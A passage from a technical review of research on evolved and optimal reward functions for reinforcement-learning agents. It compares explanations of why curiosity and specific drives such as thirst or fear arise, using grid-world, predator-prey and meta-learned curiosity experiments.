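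In Sorg's grid with worms and fish, the best reward switches from favoring worms to favoring fish as lifetimes get longer. The more often the agent acts at random, the longer the lifetime at which this switch happens, because such an agent tends to eat its bait on the way to the fish.

Searching for a good reward also takes computing time, which the 2010 paper does not count. Bratman and colleagues call a gain measured without counting that time weak mitigation. They call it strong mitigation if the agent does better by spending part of its computing time on finding a reward than by spending all of it on planning. They tested this in a five-by-three grid with corridors, using planning depths from 3 to 11. When the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision, it did better to plan less and search for a reward. With more time, it did better to plan deeper with the fitness-based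 reward, which was optimal at depth 11.

The crossover came at about 8 milliseconds in a larger grid where the agent planned by sampling possible futures. When that agent also had to learn its model, searching for a reward gave better results at every time limit tested. It also gave better results in the board game Othello, where no agent can plan to the end of the game. For evolution, weak mitigation may be the more relevant measure, since the work of finding a reward is spread over many generations and no individual has to do it.

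### Why an optimal planner needs no bonus

None of these experiments involves the case that matters most for the first view, in which an agent is born into one of many environments and can't know which. Even in that case, a reward for exploring isn't useful to an agent without limits, although exploration itself seems necessary.

Suppose an agent lives for ten days near two bushes. The first gives 0.6 units of fitness per day. The second gives 1 unit per day in half of all environments and nothing in the other half, and the agent can find out which only by spending a day there. If it never tries the second bush, its fitness is 6. If it tries the second bush on the first day, it gets 10 in the good environments and 5.4 in the bad ones, where it spends the remaining nine days at the first bush. The average is 7.7, so the agent should try the second bush.

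An agent that knows these odds and plans its whole life will explore with the fitness-based reward alone. It compares complete plans, including "try the second bush, then stay if it is good", and that plan's expected fitness already includes the value of the information. The agent also stops exploring when exploring would lower its expected fitness. If a fraction p of environments have a good second bush, trying it is worthwhile in a ten-day life when p is above about 0.13. With two days left, p has to be above 0.43, and on the last day above 0.6.

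A bonus can't improve on this. Where p is 0.5, it changes nothing, because the agent already tries the bush. Where p is 0.1, trying the bush gives an average of 5.86, so the agent should stay away. A bonus of 0.2 for a first visit would make it try the bush anyway and lower its fitness by 0.14 units.

The same reasoning holds for any distribution P. An agent that plans optimally, with P as its initial beliefs, picks the rule from histories to actions that has the highest expected fitness over P. An agent with any other reward also follows some such rule, so it can't do better. The argument needs three conditions:

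- The agent's initial beliefs must match P. If they don't, the agent is limited by a wrong model.
- The agent must count fitness as the outer loop does. An agent that discounts later meals while the fitness function doesn't has a limit of another kind.
- The reward must depend only on things the agent can observe anyway. A reward that rose as the agent got closer to a hidden worm would work as an extra sense, and even a perfect planner could use it.

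A bonus can also harm a good planner. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) points out that the behaviour that maximises task reward plus bonus may not maximise task reward alone. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about persistent bonuses and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

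An agent that maximizes an exploration bonus perfectly may still explore poorly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. The other keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that carry no information about the alarm. An agent that maximizes a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more always chooses the display, and so does one that maximizes surprise. Viteri and colleagues measure information, not fitness, but their result means that rewarding a perfect planner for novelty could leave it knowing less.

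Sorg's thesis describes a common shortcut in which an agent averages over all the environments it considers possible and plans as if that average were the real one. The agent updates its beliefs as it goes but ignores future learning when it plans, so it doesn't seek information. In the two-bush example with p at 0.5, it expects 0.5 units per day from the second bush and 0.6 from the first, so it never tries the second and ends up with 6 units. A bonus of slightly more than 0.1 for trying something new raises its fitness to 7.7, the same as the optimal planner's. Sorg also derives bonuses for such agents based on their uncertainty about the environment.

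Variation therefore makes an exploration bonus useful only to an agent that fails to plan for what it could learn. Other limits can make a bonus useful without any variation, as short-sighted planning does in the visible-worm experiment.

### Limits and variety in one table

The two explanations concern separate properties, so the table sorts the experiments by both. Even the "unlimited" agents had to learn the layout, so the word means only that their planning and model are good enough for their environment in the long run. One more experiment in the table comes from Sorg's thesis. It uses a version of the computer game Hunt the Wumpus in which an agent with a single arrow hunts a monster in a cave. The monster and the deadly pits are in new places in each life.

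| | One fixed environment | Varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited agent** | All five experiments of Sorg and colleagues; foraging (Singh and colleagues); worms and fish (Sorg); shallow planners in the corridor grid (Bratman and colleagues) | Boxes, and food and water (Singh and colleagues); Empty Rooms (Zheng and colleagues); Hunt the Wumpus (Sorg) |
| **Unlimited agent** | Visible worm with d of 8 or more (Sorg and colleagues); depth-11 planner (Bratman and colleagues) | None |

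The cell for unlimited agents in varied environments is empty. Sorg notes that fully optimal planning over many possible environments is intractable in general, but it would be easy in the small two-bush example. One could search over rewards there and check that no bonus beats the fitness-based reward. Since that result follows from the definitions, the experiment would mostly test the code.

The row for limited agents has a more serious gap, because no experiment in one column uses the same agent and reward space as an experiment in the other. The table shows that a bonus can do best without variety, but not how much variety adds when the agent's limits stay the same.

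### Variety among limited agents

A defender of the first view can accept the optimal-planner argument but reply that no animal or practical learning program is an optimal planner, so only the top row matters in practice. Within that row, the variety of environments may still determine which bonus is best, or whether any bonus is worth having.

The two-bush example supports this reply. If the agent always plans with the average environment and only p changes, its limit stays the same, but the value of a bonus depends on the distribution. When p is above 0.6, the agent tries the second bush anyway, so a bonus is redundant. Between about 0.13 and 0.6, a bonus helps. Below 0.13, any bonus large enough to affect the agent lowers its fitness. If p is exactly 0 or 1, all environments are alike and no bonus helps the agent.

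In the Dark Room and Windy experiments, by contrast, the agent's faulty model seems to determine the best reward far more than the environment does. The same agent faces a different obstacle in each, but the best weights are almost identical (0.267, −0.963 and 0.047 in one, and 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048 in the other). When Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards between the two environments, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step in Windy, compared with 0.0806 for the best reward, and did no worse in Dark Room. But these are only two examples, and both environments have the same basic layout, with one place that the agent can't model and a safe way around it.

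The defender can also ask why the agents are limited. In all five experiments, the agent is born knowing nothing about a world that never changes. Evolution in such a world could build the layout into the newborn's model, making much of the exploring unnecessary. The search of Sorg and colleagues could not do this because it could change only the reward. On this account, agents have to learn from experience because their environments vary, and they need a separate reward for seeking that knowledge because they are limited.

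That account doesn't cover every limit. A map of the corridors would not help an agent that can only plan three steps ahead, and it would not show a forgetful agent where it had already looked for the worm. Those agents need more computation or more memory. When computation is scarce, changing the reward can be the better use of it, even if the world stays the same. Bratman and colleagues found this below 0.22 milliseconds per decision.

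## The view that evolved rewards encode whatever the environments share

The agent's limits explain why it may need a reward other than the fitness-based one, but not what else the reward should encourage. According to the third view, that depends on what is true across the environments and helps the agent learn. A varied set of environments can therefore produce curiosity, but it can equally well produce a drive for one particular thing.

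Singh and colleagues think that rewards for basic needs and rewards for behaviour such as play differ only in degree. Sex is more directly related to evolutionary success than childhood play, but both merely predict success. An innate reward for either is useful only if the prediction holds where the animal is born.

### A drive for water

The Hungry-Thirsty experiment, in the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, shows that a varied distribution of environments can produce a specific drive. It uses the same six-by-six grid and Q-learning agent as the Boxes experiment, but one corner always has food and another always has water. Each agent's two corners are random and stay fixed for its lifetime of 75,000 steps, so there are twelve possible arrangements, twice as many as in Boxes.

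Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after ten steps on average, so the agent has to keep moving between food and water.

Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of giving values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. This was the best one:

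| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is hungry most of the time. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower for each step the agent is thirsty, although thirst itself does not reduce fitness.

In the bottom row, the agent gets twice as much reward for a meal if it is thirsty afterwards, but this difference probably means little. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it ends up fed and thirsty only if thirst returns on the same step. That happens after about one meal in ten, and the agent can't change the odds. The search could have produced quite different values there with little effect on behaviour, so not every number in an evolved reward has a purpose.

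An agent with a fitness-based reward can also learn to drink, but it has to learn the benefit of drinking from the meals that follow. Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, from the meal to the squares near the food and eventually to the drink at the start of the walk. With the evolved reward, the agent's first drink improves its reward immediately.

To see how strong the drive should be, Singh and colleagues grouped the reward functions by thirst penalty, meaning the difference between the two values in the top row. For each penalty, they plotted the highest fitness any reward function in the group achieved. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than no penalty. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

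The sizes of the rewards may explain this. A meal earns 0.5 instead of −0.01, so it makes up for about thirteen thirsty steps when the penalty is 0.04, but little more than one when the penalty is 0.4. A good feeding trip normally ends with at least five thirsty steps, because the agent should eat until thirst returns and then walk to the water. The larger the penalty, the more the agent gains by staying beside the water and going without food. But a very small penalty hardly speeds up the discovery that water matters.

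Each agent learned its own route to the water. One agent whose behaviour was plotted had learned good moves along the corridor between food and water, but its moves were mostly random in the rooms it seldom visited.

So a specific drive can evolve even when the locations of things vary. The experiment can't show that the search favors specific drives, because this reward space, like the one for Boxes, contained no reward for novelty.

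### Objects that change their meaning

Water is always useful in the Hungry-Thirsty grid. In *Evolution of Valence Systems in an Unstable Environment*, Snel and Hayes (2008) studied a world in which only some objects kept their meaning. A valence system is the part of an agent that rates things as good or bad. They extended the model in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005), who tested agents in static and dynamic environments and concluded that agents need both learning and evolution to adapt.

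Snel and Hayes use a 20-by-20 grid world with 40 plants, 40 units of water and 40 rocks. Each agent has internal levels of nutrition, hydration and health. Plants raise nutrition, water raises hydration and rocks lower health. Fitness is the product of the three average levels over a life of 1,000 steps, so an agent that neglects one need scores badly even if it meets the others well.

Each agent has two neural networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that rates the agent's situation. The actor learns from changes in the critic's ratings. The critic itself never learns, so it serves as an innate reward function. Snel and Hayes evolved the critic and the actor's starting weights together, using a genetic algorithm, which copies the better candidates with random changes. They ran it for 1,000 generations with a population of 60 and averaged their results over ten such runs.

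Every 20 generations, they swapped plants and rocks in the agents' senses. What looked like a plant now damaged health, and what looked like a rock was food. Water stayed as it was. They repeated the whole procedure with three critics:

- A critic that sensed only the surrounding objects had an average fitness of around 0.05 in both the original and the swapped world.
- A critic that sensed only the agent's internal levels did best, reaching about 0.2 in the original world and 0.15 in the swapped one.
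- A critic that sensed both reached about 0.15 and 0.08.

The critics that could sense objects came to rate water as good and both plants and rocks as slightly bad. The critics that could sense internal levels came to rate high levels as good. At birth, agents tended to approach water but behaved almost randomly towards plants and rocks. The third view predicts this pattern, because the agents inherited what stayed true through every swap and had to learn the rest. They learned to handle plants and rocks better in both worlds with the critic that sensed only internal levels, but in only one world with the other two critics.

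The critic with both kinds of input did surprisingly worse than the one with internal levels alone. It could have matched that critic by giving the objects no weight, so the search must have missed a better solution, probably because of the timing of the swaps. A critic that favoured the current food had an advantage for 20 generations, but after the swap the same preference misled its agents. Snel and Hayes also attribute the result to ratings of objects that evolution had hard-wired into the critic. The definition of the optimal reward averages over all environments at once, but this population met them in long blocks, so selection also favoured critics that encoded facts that were only temporarily true.

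The actor also encoded part of the knowledge about water, since agents headed for water before they had learned anything. If a search can change inborn behaviour as well as rewards, a regularity that all the environments share may never appear in the reward.

### Predators and pitfalls

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) replaced the usual fitness score with a process closer to natural selection. Their agents use energy and must replace it. Those that keep their energy high live longer and have more children, who inherit the parent's reward function.

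Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators. Prey eat food that appears at random places, and predators eat prey. A reward function has four weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. The last two rewards grow as the nearest visible animal gets closer. A negative weight on seeing predators amounts to fear, and a positive weight on seeing other prey makes a prey animal sociable. All weights start near zero and mutate slightly at each birth. Newborns inherit no behaviour, so each learns from scratch with a new neural network.

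Kanagawa and Doya report five runs per condition, each lasting 10.24 million steps. In the default condition, prey went through 473 to 501 generations and predators through 47 to 59. Both species evolved a strong reward for eating. Prey also evolved a reward for moving, which is a generic drive. In predators, the weight on moving was positive in some runs and negative in others, perhaps because they find food less often and need to save energy.

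Most prey evolved fear of predators in three of the five runs. In the other two, most were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to each other. Prey that feared predators coexisted with prey that were attracted to them in every run. In the run that Kanagawa and Doya analysed most closely, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One stayed in groups, while the other lived more alone and turned away from predators. The more solitary lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. The same physical world can therefore support different rewards, because an animal's success depends partly on what the other animals do.

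Kanagawa and Doya then changed the world and let rewards evolve afresh in each version:

| Condition | Average number of prey | Average number of predators | Evolved rewards in prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 349 | 23.1 | Fear in most runs |
| Predators with small mouths | 398 | 23.5 | Less fear, less sociable |
| Predators with large mouths | 331 | 22.2 | More fear, more sociable |
| Less food (0.4 items per step, not 0.5) | 375 | 18.5 | Similar fear, less sociable |
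| More food (0.6 items per step) | 342 | 25.4 | Most attracted to predators |
| Pitfalls instead of predators | 424 | None | Attracted to pitfalls, averse to one another |

The results for mouth size fit the third view well. A predator with a larger mouth can catch prey from more angles, and the more dangerous a nearby predator was, the more strongly the evolved reward penalized seeing one. The results for food supply fit less well, since fewer prey evolved fear when there was more food, even though there were also more predators. Kanagawa and Doya also had to discard eight of the 13 runs with more food because of extinctions, and the populations that survived may not be typical.

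In the last condition, a collision with a pitfall drains 10 units of energy, as much as ten items of food provide. Prey nevertheless evolved a reward for seeing pitfalls, rather than a fear of them, in all five reported runs. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this happened because food collected around the pitfalls. Prey with enough energy could survive several collisions. The food apparently outweighed the damage, so being near a pitfall went with having more children overall, and the evolved reward matched that relation.

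They conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of hunting, because the pitfalls differed from predators in several ways: they stood still, were less deadly, never changed in number and had food around them.

The pitfall result also shows that this view can explain almost any reward after the fact, which is a weakness. If the prey had evolved a fear of pitfalls instead, that could have been explained by the fact that pitfalls hurt prey in all the environments. A proper test requires a prediction made before the result is known. For example, if pitfalls became attractive because there was food near them, prey that evolve without that food should have a negative reward weight for pitfalls.

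Predators with large mouths are harder to explain on this view, because they evolved a negative weight on eating even though all predators must eat to live. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept the predators from wiping out their prey. In a run they excluded, predators with high weights on eating and on seeing prey died out after the prey population collapsed. Alternatively, predators with large mouths may have caught enough prey just by running into them, and so hardly needed the reward.

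### When a specific drive beats a generic one

A regularity can produce a specific drive only if the reward can depend on it. Singh and colleagues allow only candidate rewards that the agent's own machinery can represent. The search could find a reward for relief from thirst because the agent sensed thirst and the reward could depend on it. Kanagawa and Doya's reward has a single weight for seeing pitfalls, so it cannot favour the food around a pitfall while penalizing the pitfall itself. When a reward space lacks the right term, the search can only find the closest available substitute, which may be an exploration bonus.

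The regularity must also be reliable, and the faster an agent could learn the same thing for itself, the more reliable the regularity must be. Suppose each environment contains five kinds of object, only one of them edible. An agent tries one object a day for 20 days and gets a meal whenever it picks the edible kind. A curious agent tries new kinds until it finds the food, then sticks to it. On average it finds the food on day 3 and gets 18 meals. Another agent has an innate drive to eat berries, one of the five kinds, and never tries anything else. It gets 20 meals where berries are edible and none elsewhere. If berries are edible in a fraction q of environments, the second agent averages 20q meals and does better only if q is above 0.9.

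With k kinds of object and a life of T days, long enough to try them all, the berry drive wins when:

q > 1 − (k − 1) / 2T

In a life of 200 days, berries would have to be edible in 99% of environments, because the curious agent loses so little time by searching. In a life of six days, 67% is enough. The number of kinds of object also matters, which the first view doesn't suggest. In a life of 20 days, the threshold falls from 90% to 75% when there are eleven kinds, because an undirected search takes longer when the environment contains more useless things, so an agent gains more from knowing in advance what to look for.

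A weaker preference for berries can help even if berries are edible in far fewer environments. If the preference only makes the agent try berries first and then explore as usual, it helps whenever berries are edible in more than a fifth of environments, the rate expected by chance. The best reward in this example therefore combines curiosity with a weak preference for berries. As with thirst, the strength of a drive can matter as much as its object.

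There are facts an agent cannot learn, however long it lives. Kanagawa and Doya note that no animal can learn from its own death, so a fear of deadly predators has to be innate. Reproduction poses a similar problem. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. When the agents learned from rewards for energy alone, they lost interest in mating. A reward for mating solved this, but Griffioen and colleagues added it by hand rather than letting it evolve.

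The opposite extreme is an agent that knows everything relevant from birth. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about its expected number of descendants. Rewards for eating or sex are valuable because real agents lack that understanding. Specific drives, like curiosity, are therefore compatible with the second view. The two views differ mainly in what they try to explain, since an agent's limits create the need for extra reward and the regularities in its environments help determine what the reward is for.

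A reliable regularity may also stop holding, but the damage may be temporary if the reward can change quickly enough. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population whose reward functions kept changing while its members learned. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its reward had at first encouraged, and came to respond appropriately to new items in its surroundings.

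### Whether enough variety leaves only generic drives

A defender of the first view can accept all these examples but object that their environments are still too similar. Water quenches thirst in every Hungry-Thirsty grid, and boxes contain food in every Boxes grid. In a broad enough distribution, q in the berry example falls to one in five, which makes even the mildest preference for berries worthless, while curiosity is as useful as before. On this argument, researchers found specific drives only because they used narrow distributions.

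The argument is sound for external objects but weaker for the agent's own body, which may stay the same even when the surroundings differ greatly. The best critic in Snel and Hayes sensed no objects. A rating for high nutrition is a specific drive because it concerns one need, but it works whether the food looks like a plant or a rock. Extreme variety in the environments could therefore remove every drive for a particular object and still leave hunger and thirst.

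Curiosity also depends on regularities. Exploring has to be reasonably safe, and what the agent discovers has to stay true long enough to be useful. If the edible object changed at random every day, the curious agent in the berry example would average one meal every five days, no better than an agent that picked objects at random. Curiosity would be less useful if environments differed in these respects too.

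In every experiment described so far, at least one object has a reliable meaning. In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, only locations vary. Kanagawa and Doya evolved a separate population in each condition, so no population had to cope with all of them. Snel and Hayes came closest to removing every reliable meaning, by making two of their three kinds of object unreliable, but their critics had no input for novelty. Those critics evolved to use the agent's internal levels, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have used curiosity as well.

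An experimenter could reach that point by shuffling the effects of all objects for every newborn and letting the reward depend on objects, internal levels and novelty. No preference for a particular object should then survive. It is harder to predict whether an exploration bonus would evolve, because agents rewarded only for their internal levels might explore enough without one. Snel and Hayes's agents learned to handle plants and rocks in both worlds without any reward for novelty.

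## Whether the search finds curiosity or is handed it

An experimenter who gives a search an input for novelty has already made part of the discovery. In the foraging experiment, Singh and colleagues put a recency bonus in the reward space because they expected exploration to help, and the search only set its weight. In the Boxes experiment, Barto and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage "playing with" them, and the search produced a reward for opening boxes. One can object that neither search found anything like curiosity, because the researchers had supplied it.

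Part of the foraging result holds despite the objection. In biology, mutation supplies new traits and selection determines which spread, so one can ask why selection favours a trait without knowing where it came from. The three explanations of curiosity are about selection. The weight on recency could have been zero or negative, as the weight on model error was in Dark Room, so its large positive value is informative.

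But a supplied bonus may also win because the search has no better rewards to choose from. In the longer version of the foraging experiment, agents with the recency bonus ate only about 65% as many worms as agents whose model tracked the corridors they had checked. A reward that did the same tracking might have beaten the recency bonus, but it would have been a drive to check these particular corridors, which people wouldn't call curiosity.

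A fairer test needs a reward space that can express both curiosity and alternatives to it, and must score rewards by fitness, not by how much the agent explores. Researchers built several richer reward spaces between 2010 and 2020, but most fail one of these conditions.

### Programs that compute a reward

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) replaced the list of candidate numbers with genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs. The method starts with random programs that each compute a reward from the agent's situation. Over many generations, it changes and recombines the programs whose agents achieve the highest average fitness. Niekum used PushGP, whose programs can in principle compute anything that a computer can.

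The agents lived in the Hungry-Thirsty grid, where food and water are in two random corners and a thirsty agent cannot eat. In the simplest version of the search, the programs received two inputs, whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The evolved reward did better than the best of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues had tried. With two yes-or-no inputs, every program amounts to four numbers, however complicated its code, so the improvement came from choosing those numbers more finely and had little to do with the rich programming language.

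Niekum then added the agent's position as two more inputs. With 36 squares, a reward could now assign up to 144 different values. The larger search lagged behind the smaller one until about the tenth generation and then overtook it, ending with a slightly better reward. Niekum also added two or four meaningless inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, which slowed the search only a little.

The paper plots fitness but prints none of the evolved programs, so readers can only guess how the winning reward used the agent's position. It can't have specified which corner held food, because that corner varies. It may have rewarded being in any corner, since food and water are always in corners. This would be a specific drive based on something all twelve arrangements share.

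This search started without a novelty term and couldn't have found one, because all its inputs describe the present moment and novelty depends on the past. A reward program that receives only hunger, thirst and position gives the same reward on the thousandth visit to a square as on the first, unless it keeps a record between steps. The programs could still have made agents explore by penalizing them everywhere, as some of the rewards in the Boxes experiment did.

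Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, started with even less, only random negative rewards, and improved them by gradient ascent. After each simulated lifetime, their search worked backwards through every step to calculate how a small change in each reward would have altered the agent's fitness. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, the search took over 100 lifetimes, but only minutes of computing, to find a reward almost as good as the one Singh and colleagues had found.

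Dabney and Barto also used a grid of three rooms where the goal was in the same place for every agent. An agent's state in this grid is its location, so the reward could refer to particular squares. After 25 rounds, the learned reward led agents along a shortest path to the goal. With the goal fixed, the search built the goal's location into the reward, as the first view would predict. However, the search didn't have a novelty term available, so the result doesn't show whether rewarding the location would have worked better than a curiosity bonus.

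In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) name three classes of problem where searching for a reward may be especially useful: distributions of environments, environments that change during a lifetime, and short lifetimes. The first two are kinds of variation and the third is a limit on the agent, so the list doesn't favour one of the competing explanations. According to a note in W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the evolved rewards improved fitness only slightly in an unchanging environment, and more when the environment changed or lives were short. These gains concern evolved rewards in general, not curiosity in particular.

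### Programs assembled from the parts of curiosity

*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) searches over programs with memory, which Niekum's inputs lacked. It starts from the hypothesis that evolution produced curiosity to make animals explore early in life, when what they learn can still benefit them for a long time. The agent learns by PPO, a standard algorithm that gradually changes the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. The search keeps PPO fixed and looks for a "curiosity module" that computes the agent's reward.

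The module has two parts. One program computes a curiosity reward i from the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A second program, the combiner, mixes i with the task's reward r, taking into account how much of the agent's lifetime has passed. Alet and colleagues searched for the two parts separately.

A curiosity program is a small network of building blocks, at most seven of them. No block bears the name "novelty", but several make it easy to compute:

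| Building blocks | What they compute together |
|---|---|
| A list of recent inputs, and the average distance of a new input from the list | How unlike the recent past the present is |
| A neural network that learns during the agent's life, and the distance between its output and a target | Prediction error |
| Five networks that make the same prediction, and the variance of their outputs | Disagreement, which is high where the networks have had little training |
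| A nearest-neighbour predictor with its own memory | A guess based on similar past cases |
| Addition, subtraction, square root, average, random noise | Nothing related to exploration by themselves |

Alet and colleagues designed the language with published curiosity methods in mind, and it can express several of them. One, random network distillation, needs only two networks, a distance and a training step. The first network has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to match its output. The agent's reward is the distance between the two outputs. The reward is small in states the agent has often visited, because the second network has been trained on them many times, and large in unfamiliar states.

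After they removed duplicates and programs that could minimize their own training error without looking at the data, about 52,000 programs remained. They tried 26,000 of these, ordered by a rough prediction of how well each would do, and stopped unpromising runs early. The search took 13 days on one graphics processor, or 10 hours on the 32 they had.

The test environment was a room on a grid, in which the agent could turn or step forward and saw the room as an image. Each program's score was the number of different squares the agent visited in 2,500 steps, so the fitness function measured exploration directly. A search with that fitness function will select rewards that produce exploration, whatever the environments are like. This stage therefore can't show that curiosity is favoured as a means to something else.

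It does show that the parts are a long way from a working drive. Only about 0.5% of the programs were clearly better than the rest, although all of them came from the same kit. The best one, which Alet and colleagues call FAST, uses five blocks and works like this:

1. A network learns to guess, from the view after a step, which action the agent has just taken.
2. At each step, the network makes this guess for the view before the step and for the view after it.
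3. The agent's reward is the distance between the two guesses.

An agent gets little reward for moving through a series of views that it usually reaches by walking forward. It gets more for moving from such a view to one it usually reaches by turning. The reward is for moving between places associated with different actions, which is neither novelty nor surprise in the usual sense. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST.

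The other three were variants of a more complicated program with three networks. The first network has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into a list of 32 numbers. The other two, f and b, learn to make b(f(s)) match the first network's output for state s. If s′ is the state that follows s, b also learns to turn f(s′) back into f(s), which amounts to predicting the previous state from the next one. The reward is the distance between b(f(s)) and b(f(s′)). It is large when successive states are very different, and also when the networks make mistakes, which they do most in places the agent has seldom visited.

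Alet and colleagues believe that nobody had proposed either program before. They suspect that FAST was too simple for researchers to expect much of it, while the other was too hard to design by hand. They supplied the aim of exploring and the components of known curiosity methods, but the search found a way of exploring that they had not thought of.

Their search for the combiner is better evidence that curiosity can serve another end, because its score was the reward from a task. The task was lunar lander, a simulation in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. Among 2,500 candidate combiners, the best was:

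r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r] / (1 + i)

Here r̂ is the reward the agent learns from, t is its age in steps and T is the length of its lifetime. Suppose i is 0.1 and r is 1. At birth r̂ is 0.1 and comes entirely from curiosity. Halfway through life it is about 0.51, roughly a tenth of it from curiosity, and at the end it is about 0.92, almost all from the task. The winning formula therefore makes the agent curious when young and increasingly interested in the task as it gets older. The search was given i, r and the agent's age, but it could have selected a formula that gave curiosity little weight at birth. It selected this schedule for a single task.

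Alet and colleagues then tried the 2,000 best curiosity programs on lunar lander and on Acrobot, the two-link arm. Programs that had scored above 400 in the grid also did well on each of these tasks in more than 90% of cases. Finally, they tested the top 16 on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, with lifetimes of 500,000 steps:

| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
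|---|---|---|
| Constant values or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published curiosity methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The figures are ranges of one standard deviation around the mean reward per attempt, with two runs for each algorithm. The programs from the search did about as well as the published methods. Their lead over the weaker rewards is harder to interpret because every agent used the combiner from lunar lander. If i is always zero, the combiner gives (t/T) · r, so the agent gets almost no reward for the task early in its lifetime. The comparison doesn't include an agent that received the plain task reward from the start, which would have been a better baseline.

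A search in a single grid room produced drives that worked on a spacecraft and a four-legged robot, but the search language could express only generic drives, so this result doesn't prove that variety is unnecessary. The language's blocks adapt to whatever states and actions an environment has, and the networks start each lifetime with new random weights, so a program can't carry a fact about one room, such as the position of a door, into the next lifetime. The search therefore couldn't have found that a specific drive works better in a single environment. Alet and colleagues had wanted drives that suit very different environments and planned to use more training tasks, but they used just one because its results were already good.

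### A reward that can remember

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a fair test. Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. Its input is the agent's whole history, including states, actions, task rewards and the end of each attempt (episode). Its output is a single number, the only reward the agent learns from. The network can learn to compute novelty from the history, although no part of it does so at the start. It can also learn to reward particular objects or places.

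The search aims to maximize the lifetime return:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ r_T

Each r is a reward from the task, T is the number of steps in the agent's life, and the sum runs across episodes. Trying something bad in one episode can therefore raise the total if what the agent learns leads to better episodes later. Zheng and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much.

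Two updates happen, one nested in the other. In the inner loop, the agent changes its policy weights θ to get more of the learned reward within an episode:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

J(θ) is the total of the learned reward that the policy can expect in an episode, α is the learning rate, and ∇J(θ) is the direction in which J increases fastest. After five of these steps, the outer loop changes the reward network's weights η in the direction given by the average of:

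G × ∇ log π(a | s) × ∂θ/∂η

The last factor measures how the reward network's weights influenced what the agent learned. The middle factor measures how the agent's weights influence the probability π of the action it took, and G measures how well the rest of the agent's life went. If a reward made an action more likely and the agent's life then went well, the update strengthens that reward. Tracking this influence through thousands of policy updates would take too much computing, so Zheng and colleagues tracked it through only five and trained a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times.

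The experiments used four families of tasks in small grids. Objects A, B and C give the agent a payoff when it reaches them. In the Key-Box task, the agent must collect a key before opening any of three boxes, which have the same kinds of payoff.

| Task | What stays the same | What varies | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | The rooms, and the fact that there is one goal | The goal's position, between lifetimes | Visiting new squares until the agent finds the goal, then returning to the goal |
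| Random ABC | The ranges of the payoffs | The payoffs, between lifetimes | Trying A and C, then choosing the better one; avoiding B throughout |
| Key-Box | The need for the key, and the ranges of the payoffs | The payoffs, between lifetimes; all positions, between episodes | Getting the key, and near-optimal exploration of the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | The dates on which A and C swap payoffs | The payoffs of A and C, within a lifetime | Choosing the better object, but with less commitment just before a swap |

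In Empty Rooms, agents with the learned reward did better than agents with only the task's reward or with an added visit-count bonus. The visit-count bonus and a prediction-error bonus both kept agents exploring after they had found the goal. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, because every lifetime had contained only one goal. None of the standard exploration bonuses stops in this way, which is good evidence that the researchers didn't simply build this drive into the search.

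The reward function evolved for Random ABC has both a generic and a specific drive. Payoffs are drawn anew for each lifetime, between −1 and 1 for A, −0.5 and 0 for B, and 0 and 0.5 for C. B can never be better than C, so there is no reason to try it, but A is worth trying even though its average payoff is zero. An agent that always goes to C gets 0.25 per episode on average, while one that knows which of A and C is better gets about 0.40. Over a lifetime of 50 episodes, trying A and C once each and then always choosing the better one yields about 19.3, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

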